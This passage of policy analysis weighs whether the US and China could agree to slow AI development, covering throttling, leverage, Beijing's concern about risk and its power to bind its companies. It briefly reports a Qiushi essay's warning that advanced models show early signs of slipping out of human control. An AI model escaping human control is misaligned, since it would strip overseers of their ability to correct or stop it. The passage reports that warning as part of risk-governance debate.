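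Throttling could be useful even if it never produced a deal. By the lag formula, an open follower six months behind would catch up with a halted leader in six months, or in twelve if throttling halved the follower's pace. An American president who wanted a short pause might value those extra six months more than a promise from Beijing. But throttling would not affect models that Chinese companies have already published, and it would make any later offer of cooperation harder to believe.

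#### A larger American lead first

Anthropic takes a different view of leverage in its *2028* report, published on 14 May while Trump was in Beijing. According to Fudan University's summary, the report warns that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in chip controls, rented computers abroad and distillation to cut the American lead to a few months. Anthropic wants the government to close those loopholes. Bessent reasons similarly, and has said he doubts there would be any AI talks if China were ahead.

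One clear benefit of a larger lead is that it would allow a longer pause in a slowdown. Anthropic's position is therefore compatible with its chief executive's call for a slower pace, since a company can want its country to gain a lead and then use it to work on safety.

But a lead also gives Washington less reason to stop. If it expects to win comfortably, it may see no need for inspectors. If China expects to lose, it may rush, steal from its rival or hide its work. Xi has no guarantee that the United States would use its lead to proceed more cautiously, so Beijing might see the plan as a request to fall further behind now in exchange for talks later.

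Many Chinese commentators already interpret American policy this way. Researchers at Fudan University think that the aims of keeping American dominance and stopping China from catching up drive the debate in Washington. Their caption for a picture of Anthropic's report describes the report as a call to slow China's AI development. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the September talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the advantage, and expected American controls to tighten further.

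American hawks suspect the opposite. Fudan University cites analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations who think China joins AI talks to buy time to catch up. Bessent and the Chinese commentators each believe the other side agreed to talks because it is behind. If each government thinks the other is negotiating from weakness, each will expect to get better terms by waiting.

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published nine days before Xi arrived in Washington, was skeptical but did not rule out progress. The September results fit that view fairly well. The two leaders set up a way to talk about AI risk, which could matter in a crisis, but did not agree to slow AI development.

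### How worried Beijing is

Leverage would matter less if Chinese leaders wanted a slowdown for their own safety. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models were showing early signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

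The essay is good evidence that party officials may now discuss the danger openly. There were earlier signs too. Before the May summit, Tech Policy Press cited Sheehan's observation that an important Chinese technical committee had issued a frank assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models. China has regulated generative AI since 2023 and recently added rules for human-like chatbots and for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

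But an essay in a party journal is not an offer to negotiate. Someone who fears losing control of AI could conclude that China needs tighter rules at home, a stronger UN or a more capable model of its own, none of which requires a pause. The essay also concerns a danger that Chinese open models may not yet pose, so it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would stop their release.

Kyle Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence may help more than the essay. If they mainly want AI for factories, hospitals and offices, a ban on superintelligence would prohibit something they weren't planning to build. They would probably resist MIRI's limits unless the exemptions were generous, because the limits would stop them from training sizable models even for ordinary industrial use. They would have less reason to resist a ceiling well above present models.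 Chan expects cooperation to start much smaller, with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

### Whether Beijing could bind its companies

In AI 2027, China's promise covers one national project, but a promise made in 2026 would have to cover at least six competing developers, several of which depend on open releases to find users. If Moonshot alone stopped publishing its best models, it could lose its place to DeepSeek or Z.ai. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that risk, so the companies might accept a common limit more easily than any of them would hold back voluntarily.

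The H200 affair suggests that Beijing can impose such a rule. Washington cleared Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others to buy as many as 750,000 of the chips in total, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025. By late May, Nvidia had reportedly shipped none. CSIS attributes this to Communist Party restrictions on purchases, and in November Bessent still described a shortage of Chinese orders. If CSIS is right, several rival companies gave up chips they badly needed because the government told them to.

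Fudan University offers a second explanation, which is that the American rules made Chinese buyers worry about tampering. The rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing and give the US government a share of the revenue. Some buyers might therefore have hesitated even without an order from Beijing. The case is still stronger evidence than a draft law or a meeting with officials, because the companies suffered a real loss.

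A ban on releasing models would be harder to enforce than a ban on buying chips in one respect. Chips have to go through customs, whereas an employee with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could upload K3's 1.4 terabytes in about three hours. But companies publish models to attract customers, staff and investors, and an anonymous leak brings them none of these. Beijing could therefore probably stop nearly all deliberate releases, though some models might still be stolen or occasionally released in defiance of the ban.

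A limit on training would be harder for Beijing to enforce alone, because Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. Beijing could order Alibaba to stop a training run in a foreign data centre, but it would need the host country or the data centre's owner to confirm that the run had stopped. The American controls could help with this, since Washington already wants to know which Chinese companies rent advanced chips and where.

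Beijing would have its own doubts about whether Washington could bind American companies. The administration's AI framework is voluntary, and executives' calls for a slower pace are not legally binding. Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year AI 2040's deal begins. A slowdown that had to outlast his term would need a law or a treaty, but the next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, is due to deal with tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.
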